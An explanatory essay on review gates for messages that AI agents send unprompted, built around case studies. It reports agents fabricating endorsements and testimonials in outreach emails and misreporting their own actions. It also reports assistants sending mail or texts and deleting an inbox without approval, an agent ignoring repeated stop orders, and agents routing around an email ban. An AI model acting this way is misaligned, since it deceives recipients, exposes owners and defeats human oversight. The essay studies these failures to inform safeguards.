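# Review gates for messages that AI systems start and for replies they are asked for

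## Messages an AI system starts and messages it is asked for

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that can use tools to take several steps towards a goal on its own. With the right tools, it can send emails and texts and publish posts. An ordinary chatbot writes only after its user types something, and normally only that user reads the answer. An agent can also write to people who have never used it, and it can write when nobody has asked it for anything.

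The person or company whose name is on an AI agent's messages is usually responsible for them. One way to control what the agent sends is a review gate, which holds a message until a person or a rule approves it. Reading every message takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save, but owners are still responsible for messages they don't read. They therefore need to decide which messages need a gate, and whether messages the agent starts need a stricter one than replies.

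The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent sends a message. (Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word more broadly to include itself, businesses that build on its models, and end users.) The recipient is whoever gets the message. This is sometimes the principal, as when an assistant reminds its owner of a dentist's appointment, and sometimes an outsider. A reply answers a specific message from its recipient. First contact is a message to someone who has not written to the sender before. Many messages are neither, such as a follow-up to a customer who last wrote months ago.

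A message is AI-initiated if the system decided to send it to that recipient at that time and no person asked it to. A reply can also be AI-initiated, as when an agent watches an inbox and answers whatever arrives without its owner having asked for those replies.

### Authorised and solicited

The word "unprompted" can mean either unauthorised or unsolicited. A message is authorised if the principal asked for it or approved it, and solicited if the recipient asked for it. A message can be one without being the other.

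| | Solicited by the recipient | Not solicited by the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the principal | A chatbot answers its user's question | An agent emails a stranger because its principal told it to |
| Not authorised by the principal | An agent answers an incoming email that its owner never saw | An agent texts its owner's contacts unasked |

With the chatbot, the same person asks the question and reads the answer, so there is little reason to keep the tests apart. With the cold email, the tests give different results, because the principal wanted the message and can hardly disown it, but the stranger had no say. With the unseen email, the results are reversed. The correspondent wrote in and wants an answer, while the owner is the person most exposed, because the agent may have accepted a price or a date in the owner's name. Texting the contacts fails both tests. Bloomberg's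 *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports a case in which an assistant called OpenClaw sent a software engineer and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts too.

A principal may authorise a single message, a task, or only a goal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) draws on agency law, the law on people who act for others, to argue that a website should not treat an agent as an independent third party while it stays within the scope and purposes its user set. It also argues that an action beyond that scope violates the relationship between agent and principal. Scope is harder to state for messages. A principal who tells an agent to fill the seats at a public talk has authorised some emails, but she may not have authorised one to her former employer.

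Scheduled jobs add a further difficulty because the user authorises a job without approving the messages it will later write. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and connects to messaging apps, offers to turn a repeated request into a scheduled job. As OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains, the user confirms one plain sentence giving the schedule and the task, sees an immediate test run, and then the job runs by itself. Something similar can happen when a scheduled job needs permission to run a command on the computer. The run waits for the owner's decision, but if the owner answers "Always allow", OpenClaw lets later runs go ahead without asking. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between conversations, describes a trigger as a commitment to act under a condition. It adds that the agent needs current authority when the condition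 comes true, because an action authorised last week may no longer be permitted today.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal requirement. Its model has a ledger of the objects, purposes and actions that the user has authorised and when each permission expires. Only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal alters the ledger. The agent may take an action *a* only if the ledger permits it and if, given what the agent believes about the situation *s*, the probability that the loss *L*(*s*, *a*) exceeds a severe level *H* is at most a small tolerance ε. A large expected benefit cannot make up for a missing permission or for too high a risk. When permission is uncertain, the agent may stay silent and may usually ask, but it may not act. Good reception therefore does not count as consent, so an owner who was pleased with ten earlier messages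 has not authorised the eleventh.

It can be just as unclear whether a recipient asked for a message. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an add-on for Apple's Messages app that lets it look through a user's texts and write new ones. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that critics worried mainly about the other person in each conversation, who is not notified and cannot opt out. Someone who texts a friend a question has asked for the friend's answer, but it is a stretch to say they have asked for one from software that has read the whole history between them. The principal's permission cannot substitute for the recipient's. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same problem for bystanders who have never dealt with the agent, along with the question of whose consent should govern what the agent does to them.

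### What makes a system write first

A language model produces output only when a program runs it, so even a message that seems unprompted has a trigger. The simplest trigger is a timer. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists one-time runs ("in 20 minutes"), fixed intervals and calendar patterns such as nine o'clock every Monday.

Other triggers are events, such as a new email, a date in a calendar, or a program finishing its work. OpenClaw also lets an owner set a small script to check a condition at intervals of 30 seconds or more and wake the model only when the script finds a change. An agent started by an event may not be able to reply. The release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describe a mailbox watcher, off by default, that starts a restricted agent when mail arrives from a sender on an approved list. The watcher cannot send or modify mail.

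The remaining kind of trigger is a step that the agent chooses while pursuing a broad goal. An agent asked to fill seats at a talk may work out that a local history club would be interested, find the secretary's address and write. The principal did not name the club or say when to write, and no incoming message suggested either. OpenClaw supports such goals with "standing orders", files that give the agent permanent authority to run defined programmes of work. The software loads these files into every session.

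These triggers mix in practice. An OpenClaw job can propose the time of its own next check, within limits the owner has set, so the agent partly controls its timer. OpenClaw also experimented with inferring follow-ups from past conversations and delivering them later without the user scheduling them. It removed that feature in v2026.8.1 and now points users to schedules whose times and instructions they choose themselves.

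Whether a system speaks first is therefore a poor guide to how much it decided. Tang and colleagues call an intervention proactive only if the system introduces something its instructions did not already settle, such as when to act, a new subgoal or a commitment to some outside action. The system must also have been free to stay silent, it must have chosen based on its beliefs about the user's aims and the likely consequences, and its objective must include a benefit the user would endorse. A reminder that the user set for eight o'clock does not qualify, because the rule fixed everything in advance. A person can check such a reminder once, when setting it, but cannot yet check a message whose recipient and content the agent will choose later.

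### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw's heartbeat combines a timer with a choice. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, first published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes it as a background program that reads files, browses the web, sends email and runs commands while its owner sleeps, and that checks in on a regular cycle. The project has since rebuilt this cycle, the heartbeat, and OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* now documents it as an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which the software creates once, during setup.

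The job wakes the agent every 30 minutes, unless the company supplying the language model sets a different default interval. If the agent is busy, the job waits. It then runs the model in the agent's main conversation, although nobody has written anything there. The owner can change the interval, restrict the job to certain hours or delete it. Restarting or reconfiguring the program does not restore a deleted job.

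The next step is the checklist, a short private note called scratch that the software gives the model along with the job's instructions. A typical note might tell the agent to look for newly blocked work and report only what needs attention. The software skips the run if the owner has left the checklist explicitly empty, but goes ahead if no checklist exists. Before v2026.8.1, the checklist was a text file named HEARTBEAT.md, and the default instructions told the model to follow it strictly and not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. Current versions no longer read that file when they run. The agent can edit its own scratch during a run, so it may be following a different list from the one the owner read.

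After checking, the model either writes a message or returns NO_REPLY, a token that means there is nothing to report, and the software sends nothing. The agent can also record a result in the job's history without notifying anyone. The older heartbeat used a different token, HEARTBEAT_OK, and a cruder rule. OpenClaw looked for the token at the start or end of the answer, removed it, and dropped the remaining text if it was 300 characters or fewer. It sent longer text even if the answer had included the token.

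Any other answer goes to the delivery target. By default this is now a direct message to the owner, and if the software cannot positively identify the owner, it records a failed delivery instead of guessing. In January 2026 the default was "last", the contact or channel the agent had used most recently, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). A later version changed it to "none", so the agent ran but its answer was not sent anywhere outside. The setting determines who receives a poorly judged message. When the target is the owner, principal and recipient are the same person, so a pointless message annoys only someone who can switch the job off. With "last", the message can go to a group conversation whose other members never asked to hear from the agent.

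None of this amounts to a review gate, because the model judges whether its own message is worth sending, and no person or independent rule is used to check the text. OpenClaw's *Automation delivery* explains that the delivery setting controls only what the scheduler does with the agent's final answer. When automatic delivery is off, a scheduled job that runs in its own session can still use the agent's messaging tool if a chat route is available.

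Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents a heartbeat like OpenClaw's for the Hermes agent, in which the user types both the interval and the instruction, for instance to check every 15 minutes whether a software test has finished. The authorisation is narrower than in OpenClaw, since the user has at least written down what the agent should look for. Hermes also handles silence differently depending on who began the exchange. When a scheduled check in a messaging app produces only the silence token, the user sees nothing, because silence is the right outcome when nothing has happened. When the model returns only that token in reply to a person's message, the user gets a notice to try again, because they are waiting for an answer.

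### Approval, sampling and rate limits

Three controls are often used on automated messages. With approval, a person reads each message before it goes out and can stop it. With sampling, a person checks only a chosen share of the messages. A rate limit caps how many messages the agent may send in a given time, whatever they contain. The heartbeat's half-hour interval restricts how often the agent wakes, but an agent with a messaging tool can send many messages each time it wakes, so the interval does not work as a rate limit.

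## The AI Village: from mass email to approval for first contact

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents pursue goals together over weeks and months. AI Digest, a project of the American non-profit Sage, has run it since April 2025. For almost nine months, the agents could email strangers without anyone checking the messages. AI Digest then told them to stop, and later built a tool they can use to ask permission to contact someone. AI Digest publishes the agents' chat and activity, so outsiders can reconstruct individual emails step by step.

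### Computers, accounts and open-ended goals

Each agent is a commercial language model, such as Claude or GPT, with its own computer, internet access and a Google account that includes Gmail. According to *How the AI Village works*, by the Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith, the software shows the model a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as a click, and the software carries it out and returns a new screenshot. About every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write notes on what to remember. The agent then starts a fresh session with the recent group chat, a reminder of its goal and those notes, including any errors in them.

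AI Digest, the organiser, posts a new goal in the group chat most Mondays and perhaps one to four further messages during the week. Goals have included raising money for charity and running a merchandise shop. The experiment began with four agents working two hours a day and had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich described following it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Any viewer could write to the agents in the chat until August 2025, when AI Digest closed it to the public to see what the agents would do without help. AI Digest therefore authorised the goals and left the agents to decide whom to write to.

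This freedom mattered little at first. According to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* (2026), by the project's team, the early agents contacted people only when a goal required it, and they were usually too inept to succeed. By autumn 2025, the agents could contact people on their own.

### Three hundred emails and one refusal

On 20 October 2025 Binksmith gave the agents the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, built a website that checks which benefits a person may qualify for. The agents planned to promote it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) records that on 28 October another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered a switch to emailing charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs). By the end of that day the agents had written to more than 50 of them. The next day they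 sent urgent follow-ups stressing a "TODAY ONLY" deadline. (A language model writes AI Digest's timeline summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain mistakes.)

In November the goal changed to creating a popular daily puzzle game, and the agents began emailing games journalists and podcast hosts. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that across the two campaigns, four Claude agents attempted about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. This accidentally limited the harm, but by Christmas one of the agents had learned how to find real addresses.

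Two representatives of the charity Heifer International replied to the poverty campaign, one to Claude Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both refused. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had read and reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof".

In the emails that followed, the agents cited the validation but left out the refusal. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, although another agent, o3, had done that. Later it credited the testing to a senior director. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and it made up one or two more charities that were about to join. Opus 4.1 had understood its own refusal correctly, but dozens of emails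 later it described the tool as "validated and deploying globally". Kozobarich quotes an even more inflated claim that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

The agents' notes help explain how this happened. Kozobarich found that the agents had saved the supposed validation to memory as something to include in all future outreach. Opus 4.1's notes contained both its own record of the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim, and the software put both into every prompt. AI Village found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. A person reviewing one of the later emails would have seen a plausible endorsement from a well-known charity, and would have needed Heifer's original answer to catch the error.

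The puzzle-game emails had no such rumour behind them, but most of the agents still made things up. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials from them. Most of the Claude agents began accurately and started making things up after five to ten emails, so a reviewer who checked only the first few would have missed the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 sent only seven emails each, too few to rank the models. All of Gemini's were truthful, while GPT-5's contained made-up endorsements.

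AI Digest's account of the episode focused on honesty, and the agents were still free to write to strangers. When they next chose their own goals, on 8 December, two Claude agents decided to correspond with humans about philosophy (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025).

### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

On 22 December Binksmith asked the ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, towards a variety of people. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the full message.

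The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. By Christmas Day the count of acts had reached 157, but the summary mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada. The agents counted the emails they sent, whereas Binksmith's condition would have measured success by the recipient's opinion.

One of those emails went to Rob Pike, a programmer who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. Pike posted it on the social network Bluesky with a furious, obscene reply. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) worked out how the email came about by saving the data behind the Village's public replay page and extracting the entries that mentioned Pike.

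Claude Opus 4.5 was working through a list of famous programmers. That morning it had already emailed Anders Hejlsberg, who created the language C#, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. In its log, the agent called Pike "a legendary figure" and gave no other reason for choosing him. To find his email address, it added ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This reveals the author's email address, even if their profile hides it.

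The agent reported finding the address at 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day. It typed the address into Gmail, but its session on the computer ended before it could write more. In later sessions it added a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, and by 18:43 it had sent the email. Opus 4.5 then followed "Law M", the agents' procedure for verifying their emails. To confirm that the email had gone out, it looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checked that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. The procedure did not include checking whether Pike would want the email, and no person read it before it was sent. The agent then began considering whom to thank next.

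Other recipients also complained. Dan Abramov, a software developer, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness, and van Rossum replied "Stop." The agents probably found these complaints on 26 December, because an agent's comment in AI Digest's summary links them to a policy that Binksmith announced that day. The summary dates the complaints to 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would mean that the agent emailed Pike after people had told it to stop. That is unlikely, because the log shows that the agent did not email van Rossum until 18:28.

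### Willison's objection and the first remedy

Willison argued that AI Digest had drawn the wrong lesson from the autumn emails. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. The Pike email supports his argument. Willison did not dispute its claims about Pike's career, so a reviewer who checked only the facts might well have approved it.

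He also made a stronger claim, that humans should continue to decide whether to take up a stranger's time. A review gate only partly satisfies this, because the agent still picks the person and writes the case for contacting them. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, the agent is in effect making the decision.

Another complaint concerned the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5" at AI Village. Willison had seen people blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. The email disclosed that an AI system had written it, but it named the model more prominently than the principal, the organisation that had set the goal and provided the account.

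Binksmith replied that the agents had emailed few people until recently, so the team had not really dealt with the problem. He said the agents had email accounts because the project was testing how well they could do real work, such as organising events. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that reactions were more negative than the team would have predicted, and that the team should probably have acted when the agents began emailing organisations in the autumn.

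On 26 December the team added a line to the agents' prompt telling them not to send unsolicited emails, and repeated the instruction in a message to them. Willison at first thought it would be better to disable the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere, so some instruction would still be necessary. Disabling the accounts would have closed the easiest route, but it would also have prevented the tests that Binksmith wanted to run.

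According to AI Digest's summary, the agents immediately stopped emailing strangers and began preparing contributions to other people's open-source software. Thirty-seven minutes after announcing the ban, Binksmith extended it to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub. The original ban covered email, but the agents' goal was still to be kind to as many people as possible, and they turned to another way of reaching them.

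Later that day, someone who had contacted Opus 4.5 suggested a website where people could ask the agents for help. The agents built a prototype within hours and emailed Binksmith for approval. They spent the rest of the session checking for his answer, which did not come. Asking for permission takes little effort, but the work has to wait until someone grants it.

The agents continued to deal with people after the ban. In February 2026 their goal was to get a public park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that 13 volunteers signed up, some after finding the project through its articles and social media. The agents then emailed them confirmations. The volunteers had asked to take part, but they still relied on the agents for correct information. All the documents for one park gave the wrong address, which would have sent volunteers to a different park three miles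 away. One of the agents found the error before the event.

### The approval tool

AI Digest now lets agents make first contact with people if a member of its team approves. According to Binksmith, an agent must use a "request outreach approval" tool before it contacts a real person or posts on a website meant mainly for humans. The agent submits the recipient's name and the message. If the team denies the request, the software prompts the agent not to go ahead.

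The test is whether the message would provide "substantial value" to the human recipient. An email could be accurate and serve the agent's goal but still fail this test. AI Digest introduced the system because its agents often overestimated the value of their messages to recipients or did not consider it at all.

A reviewer's estimate of value may be wrong, however, and it does not replace the recipient's consent. In December, the people who now run the gate underestimated how badly strangers would take the emails. It is unclear whether they would have approved the one to Pike before seeing his reaction. They would probably refuse it today, but that does not show that reviewers judge well in general. The Heifer emails would have been hard to judge for another reason. A free tool backed by a major charity sounds valuable, and the team could not have told from the recipient and content alone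 that the backing was imaginary.

Approval also changes what the principal has authorised. In 2025 AI Digest could truthfully say that it had set a goal and the agents had chosen the recipients. Once a team member has read a message and the recipient's name, AI Digest has authorised that message.

Binksmith gives no start date for the tool and no figures for requests approved or denied. The tool almost certainly came after the ban of 26 December 2025. It was in use by the time he wrote his description, which must date from April 2026 or later because it refers to more than a year of data. Researchers can apply to use AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which includes a dated log of tools added and removed and records of what the agents did, so they may be able to establish the date and count the requests. Without the counts, outsiders can't tell whether the gate stops many messages or few,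 or whether agents have largely given up asking.

### Whether the gate can stop a message

As Binksmith describes it, the tool is a form that the agents are instructed to use. They keep their Gmail accounts and unrestricted computers, and he mentions nothing that would technically prevent an agent from sending a message without asking, or after a refusal. AI Digest could make the gate harder to bypass by removing the agents' ability to send first messages themselves and having the tool send the approved text. An agent could still open another account, as Willison pointed out, but that would take extra steps.

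Some evidence suggests that instructions work on these agents. They changed their behaviour immediately in December, and *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that over the summer of 2026, some newer agents running GPT-5.6 models began restricting their own outreach more strictly than their prompts did. One filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal at the time was outreach to other AI agents. In that case, control by instruction may have failed by suppressing messages that the organisers wanted.

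The team also can't rely on the agents' own reports to check compliance. The dataset's documentation warns that agents misreport what they have done and advises researchers to compare their claims with the screenshots. In March 2026, the agents repeatedly reported opening GitHub discussions that did not exist. To find out whether refusing approval had stopped a message, the team would need to check the mail account itself.

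### Replies and other AIs

The agents do not need approval to reply to people who have contacted them, or to contact AIs outside the Village. The exemption for replies spares the team from reviewing messages that somebody is waiting for. It relies on the person having chosen to make contact, but a reply can be inaccurate even when someone asked for it. The wrong park address would have inconvenienced a volunteer just as much if they had written in to ask for it.

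The exemption for AIs may have shifted the agents' messages from people to other AIs. In spring 2026 the agents ran their second charity fundraiser and raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the agents promoted it mostly to other AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents with 37 writers, an agent that Tekofsky calls Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich adds that during the fundraiser the agents had rules against unsolicited contact with people.

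The rules may have caused this, but that is an inference, and there are at least two other explanations. First, the agents had just spent a week on an assigned goal of meeting agents outside the Village. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) lists ClawPrint among the sites where they had established themselves by the end of that week, and Tekofsky thinks they simply carried on. Second, Claude Opus models can produce huge amounts of text without having been diverted from another audience. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* describes that agent writing thousands of numbered "fragments" a day in June 2026. The move to GitHub in December is better evidence of displacement, because it came within an hour of a specific ban. A proper test would compare how much the same agents wrote in each channel before and after the approval tool appeared.

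In practice, messages to AIs can also reach people. During the March goal, the agents opened more than 20 discussions on the GitHub pages of outside agent projects, where human developers may read them. When technical faults blocked their attempts to submit a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, an outside AI agent with a human companion helped to submit it for them. Nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid review, but a rule based on who receives a message first would not cover one that another agent passes on to a person.

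### Agents that wrote to researchers in 2026

By late summer 2026, agents outside the AI Village were also emailing experts about their own circumstances. On 2 September, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier published two such emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One described an agent with a server, a small amount of cryptocurrency and 24 hours to increase that amount to $10. Its three rules prohibited using its operator's identity, forging documents or defeating identity checks, and claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. None of the rules limited whom it could contact.

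According to the email, the agent had set up its own mail server without buying a domain name or giving a phone number, and other providers had accepted six of its seven messages. If that is true, Willison was right to worry that agents would find other ways to send email. But when a reader suggested that a human might be posing as an autonomous agent, Schneier answered "Possibly", though he noted that both emails read like AI writing.

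Researchers who study AI consciousness received similar messages. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario*, drawing partly on *New York Times* reporting, describes a message in which an agent calling itself "Isabella Cognita" offered to help Cameron Berg with his research. Another agent asked Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, for money to keep it running. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, heard from an agent that had read his paper on whether AI systems have minds.

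Many emails of this kind came from iLands, a platform where people set up agents that try to earn money to pay for their own computing. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that iLands agents offered journalists, lawyers and academics services such as fact-checking an article for $20. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI ethics at New York University, estimated that he had received about 40 emails from these agents in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money.

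Someone reviewing any one of these emails before it was sent might have found it relevant and polite. The burden came from dozens of agents emailing the same person, which the owner of a single agent would not see. AI Digest can notice this pattern because one team reads every request, but on iLands only the platform could notice it.

It was also unclear to recipients who was responsible for the messages. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, describes getting a sales pitch from an iLands agent and wondering who would take responsibility for the exchange if he answered. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. People had still created the agents, though, and iLands had given them the means to send email. The company added an unsubscribe link and said it was considering rate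 limits, a way for people to stop all contact, and checks to keep several agents from approaching the same person. An unsubscribe link helps only after the first email has arrived, and Sebo had received at least 30 emails by the time he complained.

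## Personal assistants that wrote from their owners' accounts

Unlike the AI Village's agents, which emailed from their own accounts, a personal assistant usually works through its owner's accounts, so anything it sends arrives under the owner's name. In 2026, three users reported that their assistants had sent messages without approval. A fourth, who had told her assistant to wait for her approval before touching her inbox, said it started deleting her mail anyway. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the users.

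### Five hundred texts from a news assistant

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw in late January 2026. He first had it email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning, then gave it access to Apple's iMessage. OpenClaw sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

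Boyd had authorised one email a day to himself. Connecting iMessage let the agent text people, but the report mentions no request to text anyone. It also omits what the messages contained, how many went to outsiders, what triggered them and how Boyd stopped them. The model may have initiated each message, or a fault in the program may have repeated the same step hundreds of times. A cap on texts would have limited the damage in either case. Boyd said the software "wasn't buggy. It was dangerous", and he has since added his own security patches to its code.

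Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Bloomberg that the project was unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks of language models. He said the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines. That might be a fair answer to Boyd, who writes software for a living, but not to his wife and contacts, who had not chosen to use OpenClaw and had no guidelines to read.

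### An innocuous email from an investor's account

Instinct is a personal assistant that people text to have it manage their inboxes, schedule meetings and book travel. In August 2026, while it was still in private testing, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that it had sent an email from her account without checking with her. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) dates the incident to 21 August. In a post quoted by Captain Compliance, Stanton called the email "innocuous". She told the assistant that it had broken her trust, and disconnected her email account.

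The database entry is based on a single TechCrunch report and doesn't identify the recipient or the task that Stanton had given the assistant. Without knowing the task, outsiders can't tell whether Instinct invented the email or misread a request as permission to send it. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said that it had made changes to prevent some actions, which suggests that it accepted there was a problem, but the entry doesn't specify which actions.

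Two public trackers of AI failures classify the case differently. The AI Incident Database lists it as an incident, while OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated summary, treats it as a hazard because nobody had documented any harm. Stanton's complaint did not depend on harm. She wrote that one unauthorised action can reset trust to zero. This is reasonable because the assistant had skipped the step where she could have stopped a worse email.

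Disconnecting the account was the right way to stop Instinct from sending more emails, but it may not have stopped Instinct from using the owner's emails. According to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*, users reported that Instinct kept and summarised their emails even after they revoked its access.

### The alleged email to the FBI

The third case has the weakest evidence. On 20 September 2026, X user Katie Miller shared screenshots of a Reddit discussion. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) describes the claim that ChatGPT had used a person's linked Gmail account to email the FBI without permission. Miller's post drew more than 8.2 million views. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reported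 that no independent evidence confirmed the email had gone out.

Nobody has verified the screenshots, so they cannot establish what the user asked for, what the email said or whether it existed. Even genuine screenshots would show only ChatGPT's description of what it had done, and agents get such descriptions wrong, as the AI Village's agents repeatedly did. A copy of the email from the account's Sent folder would be better evidence, and an answer from the FBI would be stronger still.

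The reported promise of "no more" unauthorised actions is a weak safeguard, because a promise doesn't change the chatbot's access to the account. To be sure of preventing another email, the user would have to disconnect Gmail or revoke ChatGPT's permission to send.

### When the message carries the owner's name

Rob Pike could see from the signature that an AI system had written to him, but someone who gets an email from Stanton's address has no such clue and will normally assume she wrote it. If the email accepts a meeting, the recipient will keep the time free. If it turns down a request for investment, the founder who asked may never approach her again. An email to the FBI from a person's own address would look like a tip from that person, and investigators might call them about it.

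If the owner later explains that software sent the message, the recipient can't easily check this, and someone who regretted an email could give the same excuse. The owner also has to notice the message first. Boyd could hardly miss hundreds of texts to his own phone, but one polite email to somebody else could go unnoticed in a Sent folder for months.

People are also more likely to open a text from a friend than one from an unknown number, and they may reply with things they would not tell a stranger or a machine. Kgomo knew to wonder who was responsible for the iLands agent's email, but someone who gets a message from a friend's account has no reason to wonder, because they think they already know. A line stating that an AI assistant sent the message would help, although the recipient would still have to guess whether the owner had approved it.

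Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, point out that a user may have to answer for what an agent does on their behalf, particularly at work. An owner therefore has good reason to tell an assistant to ask before it acts, but this instruction failed when Summer Yue gave it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. On 23 February 2026, Willison (2026) published her account of connecting OpenClaw to her email. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting mail without asking.

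Willison's page describes Yue's screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. A note in one of them described a "nuclear option" of moving everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list of emails to keep. Another told the program to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the process.

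TechBriefly (2026) reported that Yue lost more than 200 emails, while Fortune (2026) reported that the agents deleted her entire inbox. Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

No email went out in this case, but she gave the kind of order an owner would give about sending one: prepare it, show me, and wait. Losing that order could do more harm with messages, because people can often recover mail from the trash but cannot take back an email that someone has read.

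### How an agent can lose an instruction

Yue said that the size of her real inbox "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it does not remember earlier steps by itself. Before each step, the software sends it a block of text called the context, which contains its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its previous actions. When the context grows close to the limit, the software compacts it by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the agent continues from there.

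Yue gave her order to wait in an ordinary chat message near the start of the job. The agent then searched the inbox, and every batch of results added to the context. If her explanation is right, the summary that replaced the early conversation kept the half-finished task of clearing out old mail but dropped her order to wait. The agent could still delete mail because the software had never required her approval.

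A summary can easily lose such a condition. The goal and the progress so far are plainly needed to continue the work, while "wait until I tell you" is only a few words in a conversation mostly about emails. Repeated summarizing makes this worse. 3DTested describes early instructions becoming hazier with each compaction, since each new summary may condense an older one.

This also explains why weeks of successful tests misled her. The small inbox did not fill the context, so the tests never included the event that seems to have removed the rule. The same may be true of an assistant that reliably asks before sending its first ten emails of the day. Its owner has learned only that it follows the rule while the rule is still in its context.

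Yue's account is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that the public record contains no session logs, full prompt or technical review by OpenClaw's developers. TechCrunch could not verify what had happened either, in a report copied by Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*. TechCrunch suggested that the agent might have skipped her latest instruction and gone back to its instructions for the test inbox.

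The agent's explanation seems to conflict with hers. When she later asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it answered "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This is poor evidence that the rule was in its context when it acted, because her question restated the rule and a language model can agree with an accusation without any record of what happened.

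The agent then wrote the rule into a file called MEMORY.md. 3DTested explains that the file's contents effectively survive compaction, so the rule should no longer disappear in a summary, but the model could still misread or ignore it. Read-only access would have been safer for Yue's task, which required only suggestions, because the agent could not have deleted mail even if it forgot its instructions. OpenClaw's later mailbox watcher is restricted in a similar way and cannot send or modify mail.

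Yue's stop messages may have failed for a related reason. CoClaw reports that OpenClaw's documentation lists plain phrases such as "stop" and "that's enough" for interrupting an agent. If the program recognises only particular phrases, her longer messages may have reached the model as ordinary chat, to be handled after it finished its current task. An owner watching their mail disappear should not have to remember the correct phrase, though some commenters suggested wording she should have used. An agent that was sending emails could also send many in the three minutes she spent typing.

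### How often agents exceed their authority

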